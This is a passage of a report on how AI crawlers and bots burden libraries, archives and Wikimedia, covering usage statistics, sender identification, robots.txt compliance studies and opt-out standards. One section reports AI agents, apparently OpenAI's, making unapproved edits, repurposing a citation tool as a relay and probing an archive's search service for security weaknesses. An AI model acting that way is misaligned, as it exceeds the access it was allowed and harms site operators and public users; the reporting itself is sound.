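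The same thing happens to the statistics that publishers report to libraries. Érudit, a Canadian platform for scholarly journals, follows COUNTER, an international standard for counting views and downloads, which requires it to identify visits by bots. In *The Bot challenge and AI opportunities at Érudit*, Cormier and Terrat (2026) report that Érudit excluded over half of its traffic between June 1 and September 1, 2025 as bots, and mention that Duke University has reported 90%. Érudit has since installed a program that tests visitors' browsers, which has reduced bot visits and kept the work of cleaning up the usage reports manageable.

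These counts matter because people use them to decide what to fund. A library choosing which subscriptions to keep may divide the price of each by its number of downloads, and a university can do much the same when deciding whether to keep paying for a digital archive. If a collection costs $10,000 a month to run and its count drops from a million visits a month to 125,000, its apparent cost per visit rises from one cent to eight, even though the collection and its readers haven't changed.

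An institution that removes bots from its usage figures may be worse off than one that doesn't. One of Weinberg's respondents said that leaders cared about the institution's COUNTER figures only in comparison with those of a historical rival. If the rival is slower to filter out its bots, it will appear to have more use. Another respondent's board looked only at the total number of visitors. Comparisons over time are also unreliable. Casden and colleagues expect undetected bots to have massively distorted figures from before an institution had effective defences, so a sharp fall afterwards may mean only that the defences work.

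A cautious filter leaves bots in the count, while a strict one removes people who use unusual browsers or share an address with a crawler. The figure of 125,000 depends on which traffic the staff suspected of coming from bots, and nobody can check it against a known number of readers.

Bot searches can also mislead public and school libraries about which books to buy. *Bots Attacking & Scraping Library Catalogs* (Stroshane, 2026), a post for the American Library Association, explains that librarians review searches for authors and titles that people couldn't find, and buy some of them. If the searches came from bots, the library may spend money on books that none of its readers asked for. The bots described in the post rapidly search for hundreds of authors by their full names, all spelled correctly, sometimes in every school of a district.

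These bots may not be AI crawlers. Stroshane's post reproduces a page from Take Back the Classroom, a campaign that checks American school catalogues against a list of books it considers inappropriate and recruits volunteers to help with catalogues that require a password. A bot would clearly be useful to somebody looking for particular authors in school libraries, and an administrator who saw only the traffic could easily have attributed it to AI.

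### Four times the pageviews at HDX

The Humanitarian Data Exchange (HDX) is a United Nations platform where aid organisations share data. The Centre for Humanitarian Data (2026), which runs HDX, measures use of the data mainly through web traffic, but that count stopped being useful. In 2025, surges in server demand reached 20 to 30 times the normal level. Even after staff blocked suspicious addresses, capped the number of requests and filtered by location, among other measures, unique pageviews were still four times the 2024 figure.

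The Centre doesn't take the fourfold rise at face value, although it would be a wonderful result for a platform meant to get humanitarian data used. It sorts visitors into wanted bots, unwanted bots and a "grey zone" of visitors that provide nothing to identify them. Wanted bots include search engines and AI crawlers that declare what they are doing, while unwanted bots include aggressive scrapers and programs trying to take the site down. Because the grey-zone visitors can't be identified, nobody knows how much of the rise came from people.

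Some automated visits have value. The Centre wants humanitarian data to appear in chatbots' answers. When an aid worker asks a chatbot how many people a flood has displaced, and the chatbot fetches a page from HDX, the aid worker has used the data even though a bot made the visit. Weinberg's respondents were also unsure whether to count bots as users. If they did, they might one day have to explain a fall in bot visits to their board, and perhaps even try to attract more of them.

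The Centre has concluded that unique visitors and monthly active users are no longer enough. It is experimenting with tracking groups of users by their behaviour, such as people who search and then download a dataset. This should remove crawlers that just follow every link. It may work less well against AI agents, because an agent someone has sent to find a dataset will also search and then download, although that download may be a sign of real use.

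### Canada, and the picture in late 2026

Reports from two of Canada's national broadcasters in November 2026 show that bots were still a problem for university libraries about two years after the first public warnings to libraries. CBC's *University libraries are being swarmed by AI bots* (Maimann, 2026) reported on November 5 that bots were slowing or crashing sites meant for students, researchers and the public. On November 17, CTV's *'Swamped by bots'* (Otis, 2026) described university library websites as overwhelmed by bots scraping data to train generative AI.

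The Canadian Association of Research Libraries' *Canadian Repositories Community of Practice October Call* (2025) was about "The Attack of the Bots", and its announcement described "especially devastating effects" on libraries, archives and museums. McGill's crashes and Érudit's heavy bot traffic over the summer are two of the cases behind that concern.

An institution's situation can improve quickly. McGill went from hourly crashes to none once it had the right technology and an IT department able to install it. A survey in April 2025 would have recorded McGill's repository as in crisis, but by that autumn it might have recorded the problem as solved, with a new service to maintain. The percentages from spring 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how many sites are failing now, because more institutions have defences and crawlers have probably reached more institutions.

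Outside Canada, reports from 2026 also describe a continuing burden. According to the abstract of EDUCAUSE's *Bots Behaving Badly* (2026), a poster at a higher education technology conference, bot traffic linked to AI has taken up increasing amounts of time, labour and money at the hosts of research collections since 2022. The abstract also expresses doubt that these hosts can keep public collections open on the present terms. Like most accounts of the problem, it comes from people who have to deal with it, who know what they are spending but have little reason to write about months without trouble.

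### The missing total

Nobody appears to have added up what crawlers cost memory institutions, even for a single country. The published figures are hard to add together. Maryland gives a rough annual amount for protection services, North Carolina gives a number of people and days, and the hosting company gives a percentage of its undisclosed fees. Adding the host's extra costs to its customers' higher fees would also count some of the same money twice.

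The total cost can't be estimated reliably from the surveys. Their respondents chose to take part, so the results don't show how many institutions are affected. The effects also vary widely, from a consortium that noticed nothing, to a museum that pays a slightly higher hosting fee, to a university that spent months rebuilding its defences. An average cost depends on how many institutions of each kind there are, and without those numbers an estimate of the total could be almost any figure.

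Staff time is probably a large part of the cost and may be the hardest part to identify in the accounts. A salaried engineer who spends a weekend restarting servers may add nothing to the library's expenses for that month, but such work can delay a catalogue improvement by a year or lead somebody to take a job elsewhere.

There is also no estimate of how much reading, teaching and research people lost while sites were down. The collection with a three-minute incident every day is down for about 18 hours a year. Few readers would have noticed if those outages fell at night, but North Carolina's worst days came during finals.

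## Who sends the traffic?

When the University of North Carolina's library received 11,329 searches for Finnish music in one day, its staff had four clues to who sent them: the name each visitor gave, its IP address, the owner of the network it came from, and what it did on the site. The clues agree and take only a few minutes to check when a search engine wants people to recognise its crawler, but each can fail to identify a sender that wants to stay unknown.

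### What an administrator can check

The name a crawler gives in its user agent string is the easiest clue to read and also the easiest to fake. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia volunteers, quotes the Wikimedia engineer Giuseppe Lavagetto on visitors that identify themselves as the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. He said most of that traffic came from many cloud companies, large and small, and not from OpenAI or Anthropic, and that the same was true of all the major crawlers.

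"Most" could mean 51% or 95%. Either way, an administrator who counted requests by name would have blamed those companies for at least twice the traffic they sent under those names. Many sites admit well-known crawlers and block unknown ones, so using a well-known crawler's name can help another crawler get in.

Published addresses are a better check, and CGSpace's administrator can use them to test the visitor that posed as Googlebot. A match is good evidence of who sent the request. A mismatch shows that the visitor isn't the declared crawler, but not who sent it. The crawler's company could still have sent it from another address or paid another firm to collect the pages.

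Public registries also record which organisation holds each block of addresses, which is how the Perseus Digital Library traced its week of trouble to Alibaba. But Alibaba also rents out computers, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do, and the registry lists the cloud company rather than its customer. The cloud company presumably knows who the customer is, but a small archive can't force it to say. Some businesses also sell access to ordinary household internet connections. A crawler that uses them appears in the registry under a telephone company, as the archive's real readers do.

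A crawler's behaviour is harder to disguise, since copying a whole collection means requesting all of it. The crawler may follow every link or apply 25 filters to one search. But administrators usually judge behaviour one address at a time. An address that makes 600,000 requests in a day clearly doesn't belong to a student, but if those requests are spread across 200,000 addresses, each makes only three, fewer than a student needs to find a book.

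Staff can still look for patterns across addresses, such as thousands of visitors who are all interested in Finnish music. They can infer from this that a single program probably sent the visits, but not who owns the program or what the owner wanted the pages for.

### The visitors from Brazil

Even an organisation with plenty of data can mistake bots for people. In about May 2025, Wikimedia noticed an unusually large number of apparently human visitors to Wikipedia, mostly from Brazil. It changed its rules for detecting bots, reclassified its traffic from March to August, and found that much of the extra traffic in May and June came from bots built to avoid detection. Wikimedia published the finding in October 2025.

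With those bots excluded, human pageviews over the previous few months were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. The disguised visits had hidden the fall. For example, if Wikipedia had 100 human views in one month of 2024 and 92 a year later, ten views from disguised bots in the second month would have brought the count to 102, and Wikimedia would have reported a small rise.

If the 2024 figures also included disguised bots that the older rules missed, Wikimedia overestimated human traffic that year, and the true fall was smaller than 8%. Wikimedia attributes the fall to changes in how people look for information, including the use of social media and search engines that answer questions directly.

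The new rules could separate bots from people, but that doesn't identify who ran the bots. If a disguised visit appears to come from Brazil, that doesn't establish that an AI company sent it, or even that anyone in Brazil was involved.

### The possible senders

AI companies' declared crawlers are the easiest to identify, so they are probably over-represented in complaints. An administrator who blames GPTBot may be right if the requests come from the IP addresses OpenAI publishes for it. The administrator then knows which company to contact, whether or not the crawler obeys robots.txt.

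Firms that build datasets for others are harder to identify. Common Crawl names its crawler CCBot, but other businesses that collect web pages to order or sell ready-made collections have less reason to identify themselves. A library's logs don't show which AI companies buy these collections, so the library could block every crawler a company runs and still have its pages used in that company's training data.

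Most libraries welcome search engines, but search crawlers can also cause trouble. One visit by Google's main crawler may now serve both ordinary search and AI answers.

Fetches made for a chatbot's user should look quite different. They depend on what people ask about, so many are for pages that other people also want, which a cache can supply with little load on the server. Enough people asking questions at once could cause a flood of these requests, but a program that requests every page of a catalogue in order is probably not doing so to answer a user's question.

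Some senders have no connection to AI. In 2023, for example, a home-made script took down the cuneiform library. The bots that Stroshane described for the American Library Association, which search school catalogues for long lists of authors, may also be unrelated to AI, since such searches would suit the Take Back the Classroom campaign.

That evidence is circumstantial. As is often the case, the behaviour is better evidence of the searches' purpose than of who ran them. A volunteer acting alone or a school district checking its own shelves could produce much the same searches as a campaign. But they don't look like the work of an AI crawler, because a crawler collecting text has no reason to start from a list of authors and check, school after school, whether a library owns their books.

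AI agents are the newest possibility, and two cases from 2026 are the best documented.

### Four days at Wikidata

Wikidata is a free database that Wikimedia runs alongside Wikipedia. It holds facts, such as dates, places and people, and the links between them. Researchers, librarians and programmers can use its query service to search the whole database, for example for every botanist born in Finland before 1800. One badly built query can keep the database busy for a long time, so a visitor can strain it with only a few.

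Wikimedia's engineers reported in their public work log that "aggressive scrapers" began to hit the query service on May 7, 2026 (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad*, 2026). The database slowed down, and many users' queries timed out.

The query service's database rejects requests when it is overloaded, and it also rejected requests from the program that brings it the latest edits from Wikidata. Its answers therefore went out of date. Another safeguard slows down traffic to Wikidata itself when the query service falls too far behind. This safeguard also took effect, so the overload began to affect people and programs using the main site.

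Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), which summarises Wikimedia's incident report, states that the outage lasted just under four days. At the worst point, half of all outside requests timed out, and six servers were answering from data more than 20 hours old.

On Friday the engineers took the affected data centre out of service so that it could catch up, then limited the visitors that seemed to be causing the load. They identified these visitors from a sample of one in every 128 requests to all Wikimedia sites. The outage continued through the weekend. On Monday they checked the query service's own logs and found a scraper that was not in the sample. After they wrote a rule to limit it, the timeout rate returned to normal.

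A sample like that is a sensible way to find one very busy visitor. It is much worse at finding a sender who uses many addresses, because an address that makes ten requests has about a 92% chance of never appearing in the sample. It can also miss a visitor that sends only a few very demanding requests, because it counts requests and not the work each one causes.

Nobody named the sender in the engineers' log. Five months later, on October 5, Wikimedia announced that it had found activity on its sites by AI agents it believes OpenAI operated. According to the statement, which Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes at length, the agents made millions of automated requests to Wikimedia's interfaces for programs, crawled millions of pages, mainly on Wikidata and Wikimedia Commons, and sent hundreds of thousands of questions to the query service. Wikimedia said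 this traffic "may have contributed" to the May outage.

The evidence for these two claims differs. The first is that the agents were OpenAI's. Wikimedia based this on its own investigation and, according to Novaknown, on research by outside groups including METR, which evaluates AI models, and Transluce, a San Francisco lab that monitors AI activity. Wikimedia also published a list of the edits it attributes to the agents, so others can check at least that part of the evidence. OpenAI hasn't rejected the finding. In Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026), a Reuters story, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company appreciated the "detailed findings" and was working with Wikimedia to analyse the activity.

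The second claim, that the agents helped cause the outage, has much less support, and Wikimedia made it tentatively. Novaknown points out that Wikimedia has not said whether OpenAI's agents were the scraper the sample missed. If the agents sent 300,000 questions, all within the four days, they would have averaged fewer than one a second, which could be a heavy or a trivial load depending on the questions. If the questions were spread over several months, the agents may have had little to do with the outage.

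The query service was already in poor shape. It depends on database software that, according to Novaknown, its makers abandoned in 2018, and scrapers had taken the service down completely in January. Wikimedia Phabricator's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025) records that engineers saw no "blatantly abusive traffic" with their usual tools during an earlier overload. The traffic that brought the service down in May quite possibly came from several senders, but it didn't have to be extraordinarily heavy to do so.

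News reports can easily drop the "may". The same Reuters story also quotes Wikimedia as saying that the agents' visits and questions seemed to have triggered the disruption, which is a stronger claim than the wording Bot Mutiny quotes. A reader who saw only that sentence would think the cause was settled.

### When the visitor does more than read

Some of the agents on Wikimedia's sites tried to do more than copy pages as crawlers do. They made test edits, almost all in areas set aside for practice, without seeking the approval that Wikipedia requires for bots. They also changed the settings of a citation tool, which Wikimedia thinks was an attempt to turn it into a relay for fetching material from other websites. They tried and failed to use a public note-taking tool as a relay too.

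Relays are a security problem, and they also make it harder to tell who sent a request. If an agent fetches a museum's page through somebody else's tool, the museum sees that tool's address. If the attempts on the note-taking tool had succeeded, another site's administrator might have traced the address to Wikimedia and sent the complaint there.

Wikimedia found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data. According to Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, it complained about how much work it took to find out who was responsible, and asked AI companies to make their systems easy for non-profit site owners to identify. Greig also reports that researchers had accused OpenAI's agents of scraping the sites of more than 50 public and private organisations over six months.

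The sender should have the best evidence, since it has records of what its own systems did, but OpenAI is finding its records hard to review. Bot Mutiny reports that the company is checking 50 petabytes of them for unintended activity by its agents, which costs more than $500,000 a day. By September 26 it had notified more than 100 organisations. Novaknown notes that OpenAI may send a notice even when it can't tell whether the data its agents reached was public, so the number isn't a count of break-ins.

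A library can't do any of this itself. It has only its own logs and whatever the company chooses to tell it, so its staff may never learn that an agent visited unless the company or an outside researcher contacts them.

### Divorce records in Ottawa

The other case directly involves a memory institution, Library and Archives Canada. On September 30, 2026, Transluce published a report on what it called aggressive attempts by AI agents to reach public data on Canadian and American government websites, including the institution's. paNOW's *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026), a Canadian Press story, reports 899 search requests on May 28 and June 9 concerning divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of the requests probed the search service for security weaknesses, but the attempt failed.

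Transluce does not confidently attribute the attempt to OpenAI, saying only that the tactics match those of agents it has attributed to OpenAI from around the same time. The similarity is suggestive, but other companies' agents might well behave the same way, particularly when they get stuck on similar tasks. OpenAI told Reuters, without admitting or denying the attempt, that it was reviewing reports that its models had tried to access publicly available information on Canadian government sites (BNN Bloomberg, *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says*, 2026).

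Canadian authorities saw no indication that anyone had compromised government systems. According to Riehl (2026), in *"No indication" AI agents breached government systems following attack attempt*, Canada's signals intelligence agency added that public government websites routinely receive requests like these. If so, 13 hostile requests would hardly have stood out, and without Transluce the archive might have had no reason to connect them with an AI agent.

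The 899 requests over two days were a negligible load on the server. North Carolina's catalogue received about that many every two minutes on its worst day. The case is included here because the agent seems to have been looking for a particular set of old records, seven years of Canadian divorces, as a genealogist or historian might. When ordinary searching didn't get them, it tried something else. Someone building a training dataset would be unlikely to start with those records.

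### How much of it is training?

"Training" usually means copying pages into a dataset. But a company can also train a model by having it practise tasks, some of which may involve the live web. Novaknown reports that OpenAI paused the training of its latest models after its agents probed American government sites, which suggests that at least some of the agents were models still in training. Their requests would count as training traffic in one sense, even if no page they fetched went into a dataset.

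The best figures on copying are still Cloudflare's for June 2026, which put training crawlers at 52% and mixed-purpose crawlers at over 36%. Training's share is therefore between 52% and about 88%, depending on how much of the mixed crawling fed training. Everything else, including separate search crawlers and fetches for chatbot users, comes to less than 12%.

Those figures leave out disguised bots, which are the ones many institutions are struggling with. Suppose declared crawlers make 40% of a library's automated requests, with the same mix of purposes as in Cloudflare's data, and unidentified bots make the other 60%. Training then accounts for at least 21% of those requests if none of the unidentified bots collect training data, and as much as 95% if all of them do. The 40% is hypothetical, but any plausible value gives a range nearly as wide.

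The bots' behavior narrows the possibilities a little. Some swarms try to copy everything, including every size of every image, and return about once a month to do it again. That pattern fits building or refreshing a dataset much better than answering questions. It is the main reason to believe Wikimedia's claim that programs collecting images for AI models account for most of the growth in its media traffic. But a company building a search index, or one hoping to sell the copies, would also want everything.

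Training is the largest declared purpose of AI crawling, and there is reason to suspect that training also drives much of the disguised bulk copying. Attributing a particular outage to training, however, requires tracing the sender. North Carolina's engineers, who studied their attackers more closely than most, suspected AI training but couldn't prove it. The Wikidata outage has a named suspect, but the suspect's agents were querying a database as well as copying pages, and nobody has established what the query results were for.

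A library's opt-out from AI training is aimed at companies that collect training data and are willing to identify themselves, so it would have done nothing about the school catalogue searches and probably nothing about the agent looking for divorce records.

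## Do crawlers obey robots.txt?

The best-known crawlers mostly obey robots.txt. In tests, crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon stayed away from sites that disallowed them in the file. Yet none of the institutions that answered Weinberg's questionnaire in 2025 found robots.txt a significant help.

### A four-line example

A library that wanted to protect its catalogue search and keep its pages out of OpenAI's training data could post this file:

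```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /search

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

In the first two lines, the owner of this imaginary site asks every crawler not named elsewhere in the file to skip addresses that begin with "/search", which include the endless filtered results pages. In the last two, the owner asks GPTBot to stay off the whole site.

A crawler looks for a group of lines with its own name and uses the general group only if there isn't one. If the library added a group that allowed Googlebot everywhere, Googlebot would stop following the "/search" rule and could crawl the filters.

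The file can name programs and paths but not purposes, so it has no line for "index this, but don't train on it". The library can get that effect with OpenAI only because OpenAI runs separate crawlers for the two jobs and publishes their names. A new company's crawler falls under the first group, so the file allows it to copy everything except the search pages until the library learns of it and adds a rule. Some crawlers honour the line that sets a pause between requests, although it isn't part of the official standard. Following any line in the file is voluntary.

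### Why search engines went along with it

The robots.txt convention dates from 1994, but the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, made it a formal standard only in 2022. Search engines followed it voluntarily for decades. A search engine has to return to a site regularly to keep its index fresh, so it has good reason not to annoy an owner who could block its addresses in minutes. The file also keeps a crawler from wasting time on useless pages. Site owners, in turn, had little reason to shut out a program that sent them readers.

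AI answers weaken this arrangement, because a reader who already has the answer may not visit the page. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a new file for setting out terms of access, summarises a Pew Research Center study of 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary, and in 15% when it didn't. They clicked a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits that had one. Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference, and Google may show them mostly for questions that can be answered in a sentence or two.

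A company that collects training data also needs the owner's goodwill less, since it can use one copy for years. If it obeys robots.txt, it ends up with less data than a competitor that doesn't. But ignoring the file risks lawsuits, bad publicity and blocks, which is presumably why the largest companies promise to comply. *terms.txt* describes robots.txt as "a preference signal being asked to do the work of a licensing system".

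### Four files at Duke University

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University study, is the most detailed test of compliance. It covers 40 days of logs from 36 university websites and identifies 130 bots that declared who they were. It also includes an experiment on one busy site, where the researchers posted four versions of robots.txt in turn for two weeks each.

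The first version of robots.txt left almost everything open. The second asked bots to wait 30 seconds between requests. The third limited most bots to a single folder, and the fourth banned them from the whole site. Kim and colleagues calculated what share of each bot's requests followed the rule in force. Under the full ban, only requests for robots.txt itself counted as following the rule.

| Type of bot | 30-second pause | One folder only | Full ban |
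|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants, which fetch pages for users | 91.0% | 13.1% | 100.0% |
| Training crawlers | 56.0% | 35.2% | 77.1% |
| AI search crawlers | 89.5% | 67.3% | 34.8% |
| Search engine crawlers | 77.7% | 36.5% | 18.6% |
| Crawlers for firms that help sites rank in search | 64.5% | 83.2% | 63.9% |
| Browsers run by scripts | 3.6% | 27.8% | 1.1% |
| Average of all nine types, including three not shown | 61.8% | 31.4% | 26.1% |

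Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to comply with stricter rules. Average compliance was higher when robots.txt asked bots to pause for 30 seconds between requests than when it banned them, but the averages overstate the effect of the pause. Many bots already waited that long, and a bot that made only one request counted as compliant. It is more informative to check whether each bot changed its behaviour when the rule changed. By the study's own significance tests, 6 of 27 bots moved closer to compliance when the pause was introduced, and 12 did so when the ban was introduced. Some of those changes were tiny, but the ban clearly influenced more bots than the pause did.

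The rows can also mislead because a few bots dominate them. The figures for AI assistants, for example, are identical to those for ChatGPT-User. Under the ban, GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Amazon's Amazonbot also scored 100%, but Bytespider, the training crawler of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, scored 2.8%.

Apple's crawler, Applebot, scored only 4.3% under the ban, although Apple promises to respect robots.txt. Apple tells site owners that if a file has rules for Googlebot but none for Applebot, Applebot will follow Googlebot's. The university had asked the researchers to exempt eight search-related bots, including Googlebot, from the two strictest files, so Applebot was quite possibly following Googlebot's exemption. Because of the exemption, the low score for search engine crawlers is also not evidence that Google or Bing ignored robots.txt.

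The bots that ignored the ban almost completely included general-purpose download tools and browsers run by scripts. One popular tool for Python programs scored 0.7% for compliance. Anybody can use these tools, so their names don't identify the person or company responsible.

### Nine visitors to two test sites

For *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024, updated 2025) built two small websites and used robots.txt to bar AI crawlers from both. One site's file barred all crawlers, and the other's listed the AI crawlers by name. Nine AI crawlers visited uninvited over six months, and seven obeyed the file, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot, Applebot and Common Crawl's CCBot. Bytespider read the file and crawled the site anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file.

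Liu and colleagues then asked AI assistants to fetch pages from the closed sites. The fetchers built into ChatGPT and Meta's assistant read robots.txt and did not fetch the pages. But ChatGPT's store also offers apps that use other companies' fetchers. Liu and colleagues found 23 such fetchers, of which 20 never requested robots.txt and only one read it properly and obeyed it. ChatGPT users could therefore have used some of these apps to reach pages that ChatGPT's own fetcher would not retrieve.

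The study also looked at site owners who want to use robots.txt but can't. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who share work online and found that 59% had never heard of the file. After reading a short explanation, 75% of that group said they would probably use it. The researchers also examined 1,182 artists' websites. More than three quarters were on one of eight hosting services, and only the paid version of one service, Wix, let customers edit the file directly. None of the Wix customers in the sample had done so. Squarespace offered a simple switch against AI crawlers, and 17% of the artists there had turned it on.

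Libraries generally have more technical help than artists do, but a small museum that rents space on a collections platform may also depend on a robots.txt file that someone else writes, perhaps one shared by all the platform's customers.

### Assistants that don't ask

The newest evidence concerns the programs that fetch pages for chatbot users. Between September 15 and November 10, 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues (*Fetch, Read, Reuse*, 2026) asked several AI services about pages on two websites that the researchers ran. Each page's address included a tag for the service being asked, so the researchers could recognise that service's requests even if they were disguised.

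In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude-User had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User never requested it, and neither did any visitor the researchers could trace to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The test file allowed everything, so the experiment shows which services request robots.txt but not how they respond to a ban. A fetcher that never requests the file can't follow it unless it gets a copy some other way.

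ChatGPT-User had obeyed Liu and colleagues' ban in November 2024, apart from that one unexplained visit, and Duke's ban in early 2025. OpenAI therefore seems to have changed its practice, which would fit the exception it now claims for fetches that a user starts. The experiments differ, though, since Chen and colleagues ran this test through OpenAI's API and Liu and colleagues used ChatGPT itself. Still, a company can stop honouring robots.txt whenever it likes, and a site owner would find out only by reading the logs.

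xAI's fetcher would be hard to find even there. It presents itself as an ordinary browser on a Mac, sends a median of six requests per question, and uses addresses on more than a thousand networks.

Chen and colleagues also tested Retry-After, a standard message that a busy server sends to tell visitors to come back later. None of the services waited. When a page returned a temporary server error, OpenAI's fetcher made three to eight requests for a single question, while Anthropic's gave up after one. Such retries add to the load on a site that is already failing. Normally, though, OpenAI and Anthropic send one request per question and reuse the page to answer other users, so their fetchers should strain an archive much less than a crawler that copies the whole collection.

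### How the studies and the libraries can both be right

The studies measure whether each crawler obeys robots.txt, but the load on a library's server depends on how many requests it receives. Suppose an archive gets 100,000 automated requests a day, of which 40,000 come from crawlers that identify themselves honestly and obey robots.txt. If the archive uses the file to block those crawlers, 60,000 requests remain, and a server that can handle only 30,000 still goes down. The staff would reasonably conclude that the file hadn't helped much, even though every crawler they could identify had obeyed it.

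In the Duke data, declared bots made about 42% of visits. The rest came from a mixture of people and programs that gave no useful name, and researchers can't calculate a compliance rate for programs they can't identify. Liu and colleagues had the same difficulty because they recognised crawlers by their user agent strings and addresses. The studies therefore mostly leave out crawlers that hide their identity, which are probably the least likely to obey.

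A librarian who adds a rule to robots.txt in the middle of an outage is unlikely to see any effect that day, because a crawler may not reread the file for days. Kim and colleagues found that fewer than 40% of the AI assistants and AI search crawlers they tracked checked the file again within a week. The swarms that Weinberg's respondents described can come and go within an hour.

An impostor using an obedient crawler's name can also make that crawler look disobedient, and Wikimedia has seen many impostors. Kim and colleagues found signs that impostors were using the names of 18 bots, but those impostors made few requests, perhaps because Duke already filters out many visitors whose addresses don't match their names. A small archive without such a filter might see "GPTBot" ignore its robots.txt every day even if the real GPTBot never visits.

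Weinberg's questionnaire may have missed institutions that solved their crawler problem with two lines of robots.txt, since they would have had less reason to answer. For them, and for institutions whose traffic comes mainly from search engine crawlers stuck in their filters, robots.txt may be enough, and it takes almost no effort to try.

### Asking about purposes instead of programs

Several groups have tried to give site owners a way to refuse AI training without naming every crawler. Early versions attracted few users. The art site DeviantArt proposed a "noai" tag for web pages, but Liu and colleagues found it on only 17 of the 10,000 most popular sites in October 2024.

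The IETF set up a working group on AI preferences in January 2025. By June the group thought it had nearly finished, according to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025). Its draft then failed the final round of comments within the group, which left the participants "back to square one", in the words of an IETF summary of a meeting in Zurich. By March 2026 they had removed many of the disputed terms, according to the minutes of an IETF meeting (2026).

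*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), the group's August draft, had just two categories, training and search. A site that wanted to appear in search but stay out of training would write "train-ai=n, search=y". Training covers using a page to adjust a model that generates content. Search covers applications that mainly point people to the original page, and it excludes summaries. A search engine could still use AI internally, and even train models on the pages, as long as the results served only search.

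That version carried a notice that its contents did not reflect consensus. By late October the proposals treated AI answers as a third, separate use, according to a Japanese guide, AI観測ラボ's *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026). Cooper (2026) reports in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the group has made progress on defining training and mostly agreed on search, but is still arguing about uses such as answers. The companion draft by Illyes and Thomson (2026), *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, which would put the preferences into robots.txt, was also still a working document in August, when the group had hoped to submit it for approval. There is therefore no standard as of late 2026.

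The opt-out that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced on October 30 came from outside this process. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic wrote the proposal, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, as an individual, and it has no formal standing at the IETF. It keeps the grammar of robots.txt but names a purpose where a crawler's name normally goes. Cooper sees this as its main advantage, because many existing crawlers could read it almost immediately and site owners would no longer have to maintain a growing list of crawler names. She expects it may become the standard in practice whatever the IETF decides, because the four companies have committed to supporting it by 2027. She also notes that it has no matching entry for search, even though companies covering nearly the whole web search market have signed up.

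The same entry will have slightly different effects at different companies. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes a voluntary signal about training foundation models. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that Google will also not use pages covered by the entry as sources for Gemini's answers. Rijo adds that Microsoft will stop honouring its older opt-out on March 1, 2027, so sites that rely on it have to switch.

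*AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes Cloudflare's own format, an extra robots.txt line with separate preferences for search, AI input and AI training. Cloudflare announced it would add this line to the files it manages for customers. In 2025, Creative Commons, whose licences many museums use, proposed a signal that instead lets the holder of a collection ask for something in return for machine use, such as credit or a contribution to the collection's upkeep. That may suit libraries better than a refusal, since many are glad for people to use their material. Like the other signals, though, it depends on the AI company's goodwill and does nothing by itself to reduce traffic.

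### The opt-out in European law

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive gives some of these signals legal weight. Article 4 lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access to analyse them by computer, unless the rights holder has reserved that use "in an appropriate manner", such as by "machine-readable means" for material online. AI companies rely on this exception for training. Cooper writes that signatories of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, including most of the largest American and European developers, have committed to following machine-readable preferences.

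National courts have begun to decide what counts as a reservation of rights. In October 2024, an Amsterdam court considered a claim by news publishers against HowardsHome, a media monitoring company. The publishers had used robots.txt to refuse particular AI crawlers, such as GPTBot, but not HowardsHome's, and the court didn't accept the file as a reservation against the company. On that reasoning, refusing some crawlers by name doesn't reserve rights against any others.

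A German case raised the question of whether a ban on automated downloads is machine-readable if it is written in ordinary language. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had downloaded one of his pictures while building a dataset of image links and captions. The site that displayed the picture prohibited automated downloads in its written terms. In 2024 a Hamburg court ruled for LAION under a separate exception for research, but suggested that written terms might be machine-readable now that AI can understand them. The appeal court also ruled for LAION in December 2025, and it didn't accept that the terms had been machine-readable when LAION made its copy in 2021. An owner who relies on written terms is therefore taking a risk that a robots.txt entry would reduce.

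Memory institutions get less from Article 4 than publishers do. Only a rights holder can reserve rights, and a library usually doesn't own the copyright in the books, letters and photographs it holds, many of which are old enough to be out of copyright. Article 3 also allows research organisations and cultural heritage institutions to copy material for scientific research even if the owner has reserved rights, which helps libraries when they use other people's collections.

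Copyright law doesn't deal with server failures caused by crawling, but an institution may have another claim under American law. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) cite a 2000 ruling that stopped an auction aggregator from crawling eBay. The court treated the crawling as interference with eBay's property, although it made up only about 1.5% of daily traffic. A later California ruling limited that approach to cases with actual damage or impairment. Pattison and colleagues think reports of overloaded sites could strengthen such claims, but they describe these lawsuits as rare and difficult. A library would also have to identify who was responsible for the crawler before it could sue.

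### The case against better signals

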